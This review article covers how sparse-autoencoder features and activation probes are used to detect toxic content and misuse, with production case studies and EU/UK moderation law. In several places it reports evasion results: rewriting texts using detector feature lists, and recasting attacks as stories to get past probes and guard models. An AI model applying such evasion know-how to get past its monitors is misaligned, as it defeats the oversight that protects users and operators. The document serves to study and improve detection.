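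The usual search for features, such as *Qwen-Scope*'s, tests only whether they correlate with toxic text, not whether the language model uses them. A flag from a detector built on features can be traced to those features even if the language model ignores them, because the detector's decision rule uses them. Whether the model uses them matters more for explaining a guard model's verdict or making a chatbot less toxic.

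### How researchers make and score labels

An SAE has too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels. They collect passages on which a feature fires, mark the tokens where it does, and ask the model what the passages have in common. The research group EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

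Researchers then score each label by how well it predicts when the feature fires. In simulation, a model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token of a new text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In detection, which takes less computation, the model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature from a mixed set. In generation, the model writes new passages that fit the label, and researchers count how many make the feature fire. When EleutherAI tried generation on 300 labels for GPT-2 features, a significant fraction of the labels produced no passages that made the feature fire.

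These scores often fail to penalise labels that are too broad, because the passages on which the feature doesn't fire are usually random ones. Suppose a feature fires on "idiot" when a writer uses the word to insult the reader, but not in "I felt like an idiot". The label "the word 'idiot'" would score well against random passages, since hardly any of them contain the word. On a forum, many posts would contain it, and a moderator would wrongly expect the feature to fire on all of them.

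In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) informally checked how accurately feature labels describe what the features detect. They had language models turn a sample of labels into search patterns, then compared the matches with where the features actually fired. About half of the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

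Labels also fit strong activations better than weak ones. EleutherAI found that labels written only from the most strongly activating passages were too narrow to describe the rest. This is a problem for *Qwen-Scope*'s rule, which flags a text on any activation above zero, however weak.

### Features that miss texts fitting their label

Even if a label fits every passage that activates a feature, the feature may stay off on many similar passages. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures this without using labels. For each feature, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short passages that activate the feature and asked for ten new ones of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

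One study tested 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and most scored well. Of the 1,347 features whose labels had high scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were at fault, people rated them without knowing their source. Among passages that had failed to activate a feature, the raters judged 79% "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

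About 6% of well-labelled features missed at least half of the passages they should have caught. The share could be higher among features useful for moderation. The researchers dropped rare features and those that stopped firing when a passage was cut to about 20 tokens, which removed almost four-fifths of the original sample. These filters would probably have removed a feature for threats that depend on an earlier sentence.

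The new passages are also modelled on the old ones, so a feature labelled "threats" could fire on every variation of "I'll kill you" and get a perfect sensitivity score, yet miss a remark about how easily someone's house might burn down. Anyone building a detector still has to measure recall on labelled examples of each kind of abuse.

Choosing a larger SAE to get more specific features may make this worse. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, across all seven designs they compared.

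### Features selected by chance

In a search through tens of thousands of features, some will separate toxic from harmless texts by luck. Suppose that 32,000 features have no connection with toxicity and that each fires on half of all texts. The largest difference in firing rates between toxic and harmless texts would still be about 0.06 with 2,000 texts of each kind, and about 0.20 with 200 of each. Luck cannot explain a difference of 0.7, but it could explain some of the smaller differences when a team has few labelled texts.

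Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs to limit the share of lucky picks. The method creates a decoy for each feature, with the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then receives the real features and the decoys together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight of its decoy, the feature's score is

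$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by some margin $t$ is therefore a fair estimate of how many useless ones win by that margin. The method keeps the features with $W_j \geq t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q$$

where $\#$ counts features and $q$ is the share of false picks that the researcher accepts on average.

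Enkhbayar set $q$ to 10% and applied the method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, using the small model Pythia-70M. Of the 512 most active features, the method kept 129. At most 11 features can have lost to their decoys by the same margin, since (1 + 11)/129 is just under 10%.

Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% carry no relevant signal. The method limits the selection of irrelevant features, but it can also miss useful ones, for example when two overlap. Its guarantee against false selections assumes that feature values roughly follow a bell curve, but most SAE features are zero on most tokens. It also doesn't protect against a biased dataset, in which an irrelevant feature really does correlate with the labels.

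### What a feature does inside the model

A label written from activating passages describes when a feature fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights to work out what a feature does once it fires. An active feature adds its decoder direction to the model's activations, and multiplying that direction by the model's output weights shows which words the feature makes more likely.

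The researchers counted a feature as having a clear meaning if its ten most favoured tokens had similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 SAEs qualified, though this figure depends on cut-offs chosen by inspection. The share was lowest in the middle layers, which toxicity detectors often use. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a feature with a clear meaning changed the favoured token's score more than switching off a comparable feature without one.

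The remaining features may still affect the model's output in ways that a label based on activating passages would not describe. In one of EleutherAI's examples, a feature fired on punctuation and words such as prepositions, with no visible pattern, but made "she" and "her" more likely as the next word.

Correlation is also a poor guide to a feature's influence on the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) had Gemma 2 9B complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by a correlation-based method barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

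They chose that example as an illustration, but the pattern held across four combinations of model and SAE. When they used a linear fit between a feature's activation and the output to predict the effect of removing the feature, they got the direction right in only 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than chance. Predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, were right in 91% to 97% of cases. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports a similar gap on a test of cultural reasoning, where one feature predicted a model's response with an AUC of at least 0.83, but switching it on changed only about 3% of answers.

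### Suppressing toxicity features

*Breaking Bad Tokens* directly tests whether models use their toxicity features. The researchers suppressed the features they had selected in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B while the models continued 1,199 sentence openings known to provoke toxic text. The open toxicity classifier Detoxify scored the continuations.

Setting the features to zero lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models therefore use these features to some extent when they write toxic text. Fine-tuning the models on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts worked better.

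The researchers also tried a stronger method, steering, which subtracts a feature's direction from the activations at every token, whether or not the feature is active. They scaled the direction by up to 2.5 times the feature's highest recorded value. At the strongest settings, toxicity fell almost to zero in GPT-2 and to about 0.11 in Gemma, lower than with any of the five other methods they compared.

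This made nearly all of GPT-2's text incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, based on GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings of 250 continuations. A toxicity classifier is likely to give gibberish a low score, so GPT-2's near-zero toxicity score means little. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before at most settings. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests changed little for either model. The largest drop was about 6%, for GPT-2 on one test.

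Steering is also weaker evidence than zeroing that a model uses a feature. Steering shows that a large push in one direction makes the text less toxic, which could be true even if the model's activations rarely move that way without intervention.

Steering Gemma with the best single feature from a 65,000-feature SAE left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with the best one from a 16,000-feature SAE, because the larger SAE divides toxicity among narrower features. Subtracting several of these features together cut the gap to 0.01.

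Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, had much less success with a medical task. They gave 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard, to Qwen 2.5 7B. A linear probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model identified only 65 of the hazards (45%) in its written answers. They then trained an SAE, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and raised the top 20 to the average level they had reached in the hazard cases the model caught. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and made none of the correct answers wrong. Doubling the strength made no difference.

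The SAE was probably a poor one. The researchers trained it on only 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on an average token, so it was hardly sparse. They also judged the model's answers by searching for keywords, and an improved search raised the share of hazards caught from 45% to 73%. But even their best method, which adds a direction computed from the activations instead of using the SAE, corrected only 19 of the 79 missed hazards and made 4 correct answers wrong.

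The probe separated the cases far better than the model's answers did, so internal signals could still be useful for detection. Basu and colleagues suggest running a probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person.

### Removing unwanted features from a classifier

Bricken and colleagues found by inspection that their bioweapons classifier relied on a feature for academic formatting. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of clean-up in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*. They trained their classifier, a logistic regression on activations from Mistral 7B, on a public collection of chatbot conversations and tested it on real user prompts from ToxicChat.

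A language model read the ten passages that activated each feature most and judged whether the feature was relevant to detecting toxic requests. The researchers treated any feature that had a clear meaning but was not plainly relevant as unwanted. They subtracted these features from the activations and added a penalty to the classifier's training loss:

$$L = \text{CE} + \beta \sum_{c \in U} |\boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{w}_c|$$

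CE is the usual classification loss, $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ holds the classifier's weights, $U$ is the set of unwanted features and $\mathbf{w}_c$ is the direction of feature $c$. The penalty grows as the classifier's weights align more closely with an unwanted direction, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

Subtracting unwanted features and adding a penalty raised F1 on ToxicChat from 41.0 to 50.4, compared with 44.8 for the best general method for preventing overfitting. Subtracting the features without the penalty left F1 at 40.8, so the penalty accounted for the whole gain. Removing a feature may not be enough because other features can carry the same information, just as a job applicant's name can reveal their gender after someone deletes the gender field. A team that removes a feature for "gay" from its detector should therefore test the detector again on harmless posts that mention gay people.

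The classifier is still a linear probe, so its individual decisions are no easier to interpret. Its F1 is well below the 72.1 that Lin and colleagues got from a small model trained on ToxicChat itself. But the study shows that labels can improve a detector even when they are only good enough to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones.

### ClassifSAE

Many platforms already have a fine-tuned classifier and would rather explain it than replace it. In that case, it does matter whether the classifier uses a feature. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) designed an SAE for that purpose, called ClassifSAE. They train it from scratch on the kind of text the classifier handles, typically 10,000 to 100,000 sentences, together with a small second classifier. The second classifier learns to reproduce the original model's predictions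 from a subset of the features, which concentrates the relevant concepts in that subset. A penalty also discourages features that fire on more than 10% of texts.

The researchers tested ClassifSAE on seven models and four tasks, including detecting offensive tweets. For each concept, they measured how often switching it off changed the classification of texts where it was active. They also measured how similar those texts were, as a stand-in for the concept's readability. The table shows averages over the four tasks for the smallest and largest models. HI-Concept is an earlier method trained to find influential concepts.

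| Method | BERT, verdicts changed | BERT, similarity | Llama 3.1 8B, verdicts changed | Llama 3.1 8B, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |
| Ordinary SAE | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |

On the smaller model, the most influential concepts were not the most coherent, so a moderator would have to choose between a reason that affected the verdict more and one that is easier to understand. On the larger model, ClassifSAE did best of these three methods on both influence and coherence.

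The similarity score does not show that a label would be right. A post that quotes an insult to complain about it may look very similar to a post that makes the insult, so a concept that fires on both would count as coherent. ClassifSAE also uses only one token per text, the token that summarises the text for the classifier, so it cannot identify the offending word.

### Auditable detectors of AI-written text

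The most complete attempt at a readable detector is for AI-written text rather than toxic content. Dugan and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B with SAEs at four layers. They had a language model label each feature from passages across its whole range of activation, then scored each label by how well it predicted the feature's activation on other documents. They kept only features whose labels scored above 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty classifies documents from these features alone.

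The table compares detectors on texts like the training data and on an unfamiliar test set. Recall is the share of AI-written texts caught at a 5% false positive rate. The SAEs had extra training on texts from the task.

| Detector | F1, familiar | Recall, familiar | F1, unfamiliar | Recall, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-style statistics | 77.9 | 36.2% | 72.0 | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 98.0 | 98.9% | 75.2 | 53.2% |
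| All SAE features | 92.6 | 86.8% | 92.2 | 89.1% |
| Only features with good labels | 91.0 | 81.4% | 92.2 | 89.2% |

When the SAEs had extra training, removing the poorly labelled features barely reduced performance on unfamiliar texts. With the published SAEs, which had no extra training, it lowered recall on those texts from 82% to 61%. A team that wants to use only readable features may therefore have to train the SAEs further on its own texts.

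Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the labels explain the detector's verdicts. For each feature, they gave a language model the label and had it rewrite documents to remove only what the label described. If the label is right, the detector's score should change by about as much as the feature had contributed. On a set of peer reviews, half of them AI-written, the score moved in the expected direction for 89% to 99% of features. On a broad mix of texts, it did so for only 60% to 81%, compared with about 50% by chance. The rewriting also changed other features somewhat, which may explain some of the mismatches.

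Giving the rewriting model the full list of active features three times in a row got 60% to 100% of AI-written documents past the detector, while simply asking it to make the text sound more human got at most 8.7% past. This is good evidence that the labels are informative, but it also means that a platform that explains every flag in this much detail makes evasion easier.

Some accurate labels describe poor reasons for classifying a text. The word "thorough" and an opening square bracket were among the strongest signs of an AI-written peer review, while a closing bracket followed by a full stop counted as evidence of a human author. These features worked almost perfectly on the peer reviews but might fail if the formatting changed. The labels let a person see this and decide whether to keep each feature.

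### Whether explanations help people decide

No study appears to have shown that feature explanations help moderators, or people appealing against a removal, make better decisions. The closest work on features is a pilot study in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026). It tested SAEfarer, a tool that ranks a classifier's features by how strongly they are associated with its errors. Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used it to explore a model that sorts news articles by topic. They found the tool helpful, but some doubted the quality of the features because several had no clear meaning or did not activate as expected on test sentences. Most also wanted to see all the features active in a text at once.

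Better evidence about how explanations affect moderators comes from a study that did not use SAEs. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came without an explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words marked as, for example, the target or a dehumanising comparison. Showing the rule made no difference to speed, but marking the words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, and 84% of the moderators preferred it. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly.

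Human annotators marked the words because the best model available had an F1 of only 53% at producing such explanations. The researchers deliberately made 10% of the explanations wrong. An SAE feature gives a moderator a short label and the token where it fired, which is closer to the marked words than to the general rule. Whether it would save time depends on how often the label is right, and nobody has reported that figure for toxicity features.

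An explanation can save time without helping people catch the detector's mistakes. An earlier experiment that Calabrese and colleagues cite found that wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. To test whether feature labels help with appeals, researchers would have to give people correct, wrong or no labels for the same removed posts, and compare how often each group got a wrongful removal reversed. No such experiment has yet shown that feature labels help the people who receive them, whatever reasons the law requires a platform to give.

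## Results from production systems

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Japanese internet company Rakuten have all reported using detectors that read a model's internal activations in their products. The three AI companies look for people who want help with weapons or hacking, while Rakuten looks for personal data. Only Rakuten's detector uses SAE features. Anthropic and Google use probes, and OpenAI describes its detectors as "activation classifiers", which could mean either. None of the four companies appears to look for insults or hate. All the figures come from the companies that built the detectors.

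In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic introduced probes that measure activations while Claude Opus 4.6 writes a response, to detect misuse for cyberattacks. They give no error rates, but expect that blocking traffic in real time would interfere with some legitimate security research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers on two of the three GPT-5.6 models. The classifiers can stop an unsafe answer partway through, and OpenAI writes elsewhere that it added them to detect cyber abuse. Together, the safeguards on the largest model block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful" activity than before. That figure does not measure accuracy, since some of the blocked activity is harmless.

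### Anthropic's probe for weapons questions

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples generated from a written policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how adding a linear probe on the chatbot's own activations let the system run with much less compute.

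The probe produces a score $z_t$ at every token $t$, so it can catch a harmful response before the chatbot has finished writing it. It takes the concatenated activations from all the chatbot's layers as input, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. The researchers estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

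One token with an unusually high score could stop a harmless response. During training, the researchers therefore average each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3, so the spike has little effect. If all 16 score 2, the average is 2, even though no single token stands out. Once the probe is in use, it keeps a running average instead:

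$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}$$

This needs only one stored number rather than the last 16 scores. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a single spike less influence.

Smoothing scores across tokens suits the detection of weapon-making instructions, which run over many tokens, but it could make a toxicity detector worse. If a two-token slur in an otherwise polite message scores 12 on each token and the 14 tokens around it score −4 each, the average is −2 and the detector misses the slur. A platform that copied this design would need a much shorter window to detect insults.

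The labels cause another problem. Each one covers a whole exchange, meaning the prompt and the response together, but the probe has to judge the exchange before it is complete. Suppose two responses open with the same harmless introduction, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the introduction. The researchers instead give most weight to the tokens that the probe rates as most harmful:

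$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\text{CE}\left(\sigma(\bar{z}_t),\, y\right), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_u e^{\bar{z}_u}}$$

As before, CE is the cross-entropy, $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. In an exchange with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 4, the last score gets 99.8% of the weight.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
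|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.37 | 4.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, rating the first two tokens as safe adds almost nothing to the probe's loss. If it is harmless, confidently rating one token as harmful adds about three times as much loss as it would under equal weights. This weighting matches the detector's use, where a single flag is enough to interrupt a response.

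Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get weapons information out of a chatbot. They set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. Smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best. The probe did better than a small guard model and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless science questions, which is similar to flagging harmless posts about abuse.

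### Screening in two stages

Anthropic's probe screens every exchange, and a guard model checks the ones it flags. The probe does not refuse anything by itself. This design, often called a cascade, works for any kind of rare content because most texts never reach the guard model, which needs more compute.

Suppose the cheap detector has recall $r_1$, false positive rate $f_1$ and cost $c_1$ per text, and the stronger one has $r_2$, $f_2$ and $c_2$. With prevalence $\pi$, the share of texts that reach the stronger model and the average cost per text are

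$$e = \pi r_1 + (1-\pi) f_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad c = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

If the two detectors' errors are independent both among toxic texts and among harmless ones, the combined recall is $r_1 r_2$ and the combined false positive rate is $f_1 f_2$.

In an invented example, two detectors each screen a million posts, 1% of them toxic. The cheaper one has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and costs $10 in total. The stronger one has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and costs $1,000.

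| Set-up | Cost | Toxic posts flagged, of 10,000 | Harmless posts flagged, of 990,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap detector alone | $10 | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| Stronger detector alone | $1,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Cheap, then stronger | $69 | 8,550 | 495 |

The cascade costs 7% as much as the stronger detector alone and raises 5% as many false alarms, but it catches 450 fewer toxic posts.

The reduction in false alarms depends heavily on the two detectors making independent errors, which real detectors rarely do. For example, both could easily flag a harmless post that quotes a slur. If all 9,900 posts that the stronger model wrongly flags were among the 49,500 that the weaker one wrongly flags, the cascade would have 9,900 false alarms, as many as the stronger model alone. Recall is less sensitive to this overlap and could only range from 85% to 90% in this example.

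Toxic posts that the cheap detector clears never reach the stronger model, so builders usually set the cheap detector's threshold low. If catching 99% of toxic posts meant flagging 20% of harmless ones at this first stage, the cascade would catch 8,910 toxic posts and raise 1,980 false alarms, at a cost of about $218.

Anthropic's earlier cascade had no probe. Its first guard model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second model on all traffic. The newer cascade starts with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, for a total near 0.055. This is about an eighth of the earlier total, as Cunningham and colleagues report.

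Their system also differs from the simple cascade in how it reaches a verdict. For exchanges that the probe flags, it combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{guard}}$$

The system can therefore refuse a request even when the guard model's score alone would not lead to a refusal. For example, if the threshold were 0, a probe score of 4 and a guard score of −1 would combine to 1.75, and the system would refuse. The researchers chose this design because the probe and the guard model ranked attacks less alike than two guard models did, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. They measured this on attempted attacks, so the result does not show how much the false alarms of the two overlap.

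The study compared four versions of the system. Costs are relative to the previous generation, which used separate guard models for prompts and responses. A serious weakness is that one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
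| One guard model for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two guard models in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard model | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to explain. The evidence for better protection is weaker, because the last figure is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for two guard models, testers would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could be due to chance.

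The last refusal rate comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, in a shadow deployment, where a system scores real conversations without acting on them. Because the system would have refused only 0.05% of all traffic, its false positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%. This is a far stricter test than most published detectors have faced. But the two versions just before it had no probe and refused slightly less, so adding the probe did not reduce refusals. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for an earlier system, though their own previous-generation version refused 0.073%. The refusal rates do not measure how many harmful requests in the live traffic the system missed.

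Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, apply the same idea without a separate model. Their detector starts with a linear probe and, if the result is unclear, adds terms for pairs of activations, then for larger groups. With a margin of 0.1, for example, it stops as soon as the estimated probability of harm is below 10% or above 90%. On harmful chatbot prompts from WildGuardMix, stopping early matched the full detector's accuracy with slightly more compute than a linear probe. This is a research result on four open models, so it is unclear how well the method would work on live traffic.

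### Long prompts at Google

Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini for its users. The published error rates come from test sets, not from that deployment.

The main difficulty was detecting requests in long prompts. Users can give Gemini about a million tokens at once, and the researchers built long test prompts by surrounding a request with large amounts of code. A linear probe that averages its scores over the prompt works well on short requests, but a 100-token request inside 900,000 tokens of code barely changes the average. Using the highest score instead detects the request but raises more false alarms on long harmless prompts.

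The chosen design applies an attention probe to every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest score. The first four detectors in the table were trained only on short prompts. The fifth is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers asked to classify each prompt.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
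| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe in windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Another variant, which added up the highest scores from 20 probe heads, flagged 82% of long harmless prompts but only about 1% of short ones. Rules that flag a text when any one feature fires are also prone to false alarms on long texts. Most forum posts are far too short for the problem to be this severe, but it could affect platforms that moderate long documents or whole threads.

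An attention probe also trained on long prompts did slightly better overall than the windowed one, with a weighted error of 2.4% against 2.6%, but cost 22 times as much to train. The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. A platform with other priorities might choose a different probe.

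Google's cascade uses a probe with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score very low, flags those that score very high, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either detector alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could be more accurate than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, but the margins of error overlap for most of these comparisons, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

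Both stages are vulnerable to deliberate evasion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the windowed probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Insults disguised as stories or in-jokes may similarly evade a toxicity detector.

### SAE features at Rakuten

Rakuten and Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, built a detector to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages that users send to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten could filter out this personal information before further processing. Goodfire describes the detector in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* and calls it the first known use of SAEs by a business to screen language model inputs.

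The detector runs a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each message and passes the activations from layer 12 through a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. A random forest classifies every token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none of them. The team could not train on real customers' data, so it trained on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested on real messages.

The SAE detector found more of the personal data than any probe on raw activations, including attention probes, and its advantage was larger on the real messages. It also did better on Japanese text and when the researchers deliberately mislabelled part of the training data. The probes did better on English text alone.

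Goodfire's result is the strongest production evidence for features, and it goes against the studies in which linear probes coped better with unfamiliar or mislabelled texts. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including the larger gap between synthetic and real messages, the Japanese text, and an SAE with fewer features than most. The task also differs because it involves classifying individual tokens. A toxicity detector that has to point to the insulting words would do something similar, but recognising abuse depends more on context than recognising a phone number does.

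The SAE detector reached an F1 of 96% at finding personal data, compared with 51% when the researchers asked the same Llama model to find it. The detector was about as accurate as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, and cost about a tenth as much as the former and a five-hundredth as much as the latter. The gap between 96% and 51% overstates the benefit of using features, because the detector had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not. DeBERTa, a much smaller text model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same task, matched the detector when they required the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when they accepted partial matches.

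Goodfire's case for features therefore rests more on convenience than on accuracy. A company can add detectors for other kinds of content without affecting the existing ones, though probes on raw activations share this benefit. Goodfire describes the features as very interpretable but has not published its analysis of them, and the random forest, like the one in NExT-Guard's variant, is hard to follow.

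### Messages between people

No social media company appears to have reported using feature-based detection for abusive posts. Chatbot companies may see little need for it, because their models seldom write abuse. OpenAI used a simulation on past conversations to forecast that its largest GPT-5.6 model would break the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns.

The closest published account of moderating messages between people is DoorDash's *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), which does not mention activations or features. It describes how the American delivery company checks millions of chat messages a day between couriers and customers for profanity, threats and sexual content. In the first version, a free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages, a cheap language model checked the rest, and a more precise model scored the remaining 0.2% from 0 to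 5 in each category. A courier who received a message scoring 4 or more in at least two categories could cancel the order.

After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million examples from this system and used them to train its own classifier. The classifier now handles 99.8% of messages, usually in under 0.3 seconds. The precise model checks the rest, which can take up to three seconds. If the training labels came from the earlier stages, the classifier may have learned to repeat their mistakes.

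Pereira reports that safety incidents of low and medium severity have fallen by 50% since the launch. The account gives no false positive rate and no estimate of how much abuse the first stage lets through. Other changes at the company may also have contributed to the fall.

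## What a platform must show before relying on such a detector

Companies that have reported on their detectors chose which figures to release, but a platform that removes people's posts has less choice. EU and British law require it to consider complaints, and EU law also requires most platforms to publish error rates for their automated tools. Neither law mentions model activations, so the same duties apply to a feature-based detector as to any other.

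### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services, is in force (EUR-Lex, 2026). It does not require platforms to search for toxic posts, but a platform that removes or hides posts takes on several duties. The table lists those that affect an automated detector, based on the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty covers |
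|---|---|---|
| 14 | All online intermediaries | Terms of service that describe the moderation tools, including algorithms and human review |
| 15 | Online intermediaries, except micro and small businesses | A report at least once a year on automated moderation, with its purposes, accuracy, possible error rate and safeguards |
| 17 | Services that store users' content | A statement of reasons to the user for each removal, demotion or suspension |
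| 20 | Online platforms, except micro and small businesses | Free complaints for at least six months after a decision |
| 21 | Online platforms, except micro and small businesses | Access to an independent body that settles disputes |
| 37, 40 and 42 | Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Independent audits, explanations of algorithms to regulators on request, and accuracy figures for each official EU language |

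Article 15 sets no maximum error rate and does not define accuracy. A detector that never flags anything can still have high accuracy, so a useful report would give the false positive rate, recall and the prevalence of toxic content.

Under Article 20, platforms have to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog about constitutional law, argues that this wording leaves room for staff to supervise the process at a higher level instead of looking at every complaint. On that reading, a detector's output could play a large part in deciding appeals against the same detector.

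Users can also take a dispute to an outside body, usually for free or a nominal fee. Its decisions do not bind the platform, but a platform that loses, for example over a wrongful removal, pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

Section 21 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires services with user posts to run a complaints procedure that is transparent and easy to use. One ground for complaint is that proactive technology, meaning tools that look for content without waiting for a report, caused a user's post to be removed or demoted in a way that the terms of service did not contemplate.

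If a platform's terms mention only threats but its detector also removes sarcastic insults, users have grounds to complain. A list of features would help the platform describe the detector's scope precisely, but a more precise description also makes it easier for users to show that a removal fell outside it.

The regulator, Ofcom, recommends in its *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, that certain services use technology that can find previously unknown images of child sexual abuse. It recommends hash matching, which compares files with a list of known ones, for terrorism content. Neither measure targets insults or hateful comments. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on detection technology for a broader range of harms.

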